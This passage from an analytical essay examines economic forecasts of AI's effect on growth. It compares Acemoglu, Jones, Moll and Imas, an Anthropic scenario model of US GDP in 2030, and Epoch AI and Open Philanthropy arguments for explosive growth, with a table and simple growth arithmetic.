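Faster research could also improve people's lives without raising GDP much. Suppose everyone spends 20 years growing up, 40 working and 20 in retirement, and a new medicine adds ten healthy years of retirement. The same number of people work, so total output could stay the same. But the population is one eighth larger, so GDP per person falls by 11%, even though hardly anyone would refuse the medicine for that reason. If people worked for some of the extra years instead, GDP would rise, but it still wouldn't include the value of being alive.

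GDP also mostly leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children or using AI to plan a family's finances. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, acknowledge that GDP may miss part of AI's benefit for reasons like this. The century of medical progress in a decade that Amodei imagines could happen without a century's worth of economic growth, because GDP mostly leaves out the benefit of longer lives.

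### Forecasts and their assumptions about research

Agrawal and colleagues trace a large disagreement between Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones over AI's effect on growth to their views on research. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add at most 0.9% to GDP over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. He left out AI's effect on science because he considered large advances there unlikely within a decade. Also in 2024, Jones used growth of perhaps 10% a year in a thought experiment about AI that speeds up innovation. He was not predicting that rate, and his later work on weak links is more cautious.

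Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect very rapid progress in what AI can do, but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. That would already be exceptional, since an economy growing 4.7% a year becomes twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, it would become ten times as rich. They have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

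In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI takes over work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
- Companies invest enough, and somebody buys the extra output.
- AI-driven cyber attacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

The second condition is a form of Baumol's cost disease. A model from economists at the Anthropic Institute suggests that the last condition may be too strict. Their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), presents three scenarios for the United States in 2030 but doesn't assign probabilities to them. It assumes that without AI, GDP grows 2% a year and the stock of ideas grows 1.67%.

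| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth in the stock of ideas per year | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |

In the extreme scenario, AI adds 13.4 percentage points to GDP growth but only 0.35 points to the growth of ideas. Faster research can therefore directly explain at most about 3% of the acceleration. Nearly all of the rest comes from using AI to produce ordinary goods and services, and from the investment that goes with it. If savers and builders responded less readily to higher returns, GDP would be 21% above its path without AI, instead of 32%.

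Research contributes so little partly because of how the model represents it. The innovation equation is the growth equation with λ = 1 and β = 2.86. Research receives a set share of GDP, so AI can increase research only by making the economy bigger. In the extreme scenario, research spending ends up about a third higher than it would be without AI. If spending stayed at that level, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10% larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6% larger.

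The model also leaves out any effect of new ideas on AI's abilities. Korinek and colleagues assume how capable AI becomes in each scenario, and say that this assumption already includes any gains from AI improving itself. Fast AI research could therefore explain the high figures without appearing in the research column. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

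Doubling research outright would have a much larger effect in the same model. Ideas would at first grow 3.3% a year instead of 1.67%, and GDP growth could rise from 2% to as much as 3.7% if investment kept up, though the increase would fade over time. The increase is this large only because the model attributes all growth in output per worker to ideas, while other estimates attribute a good part of it to management, education and learning on the job.

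Moll and Imas cite the extreme scenario as evidence that even Anthropic's model requires extreme assumptions to produce double-digit growth. That is fair, but the scenario produces it with almost no extra growth in the stock of ideas, so a few years of double-digit growth may not require automated research outside AI. The two analyses aren't fully independent, because Moll commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper, and the paper's treatment of investment is based partly on his work.

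### How production alone could make growth explode

People who expect explosive growth often start from the same point, because machines that replace workers remove a limit on production. A factory owner who buys more machines today eventually runs short of people to operate them. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, output would grow in proportion to the stock of machines:

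growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If the economy invests 20% of its output, each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows 15% a year without new ideas. If each dollar of machines produces only 40 cents, it grows 3%. This case ignores land, energy and materials, which could become the next limits on growth.

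Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that even partial automation could make growth briefly explosive if AI took over a large part of the economy's work in less than ten years. The same gain spread over 50 years would look like ordinary growth. The speed of adoption therefore affects the peak growth rate more than it affects how rich people eventually become.

Epoch AI has also built a model, *GATE* (2025), that combines automation, research and the cost of investing quickly. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that experiments with the model led Epoch AI to think explosive growth was possible in more scenarios than before, including some with labour shortages and cautious investors. It accepts that the model must leave out some bottlenecks, but warns that anyone who keeps adding them until growth looks normal may just be forcing that result.

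Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives research a larger role. It argues that before about 1880, more ideas produced more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas, so growth accelerated. Later, higher incomes no longer led families to have more children, which broke the loop. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can always build more computers. But computers can replace the additional people only if they can do the same work, including experiments and factory work, so this loop also depends on automating far more than thinking.

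The network model by Davidson and colleagues includes these loops. Korinek co-wrote both that paper and Anthropic's. In the first, automated research makes output infinite, while in the second it adds 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. The difference comes mainly from whether new ideas can improve the machines that produce the next ones.
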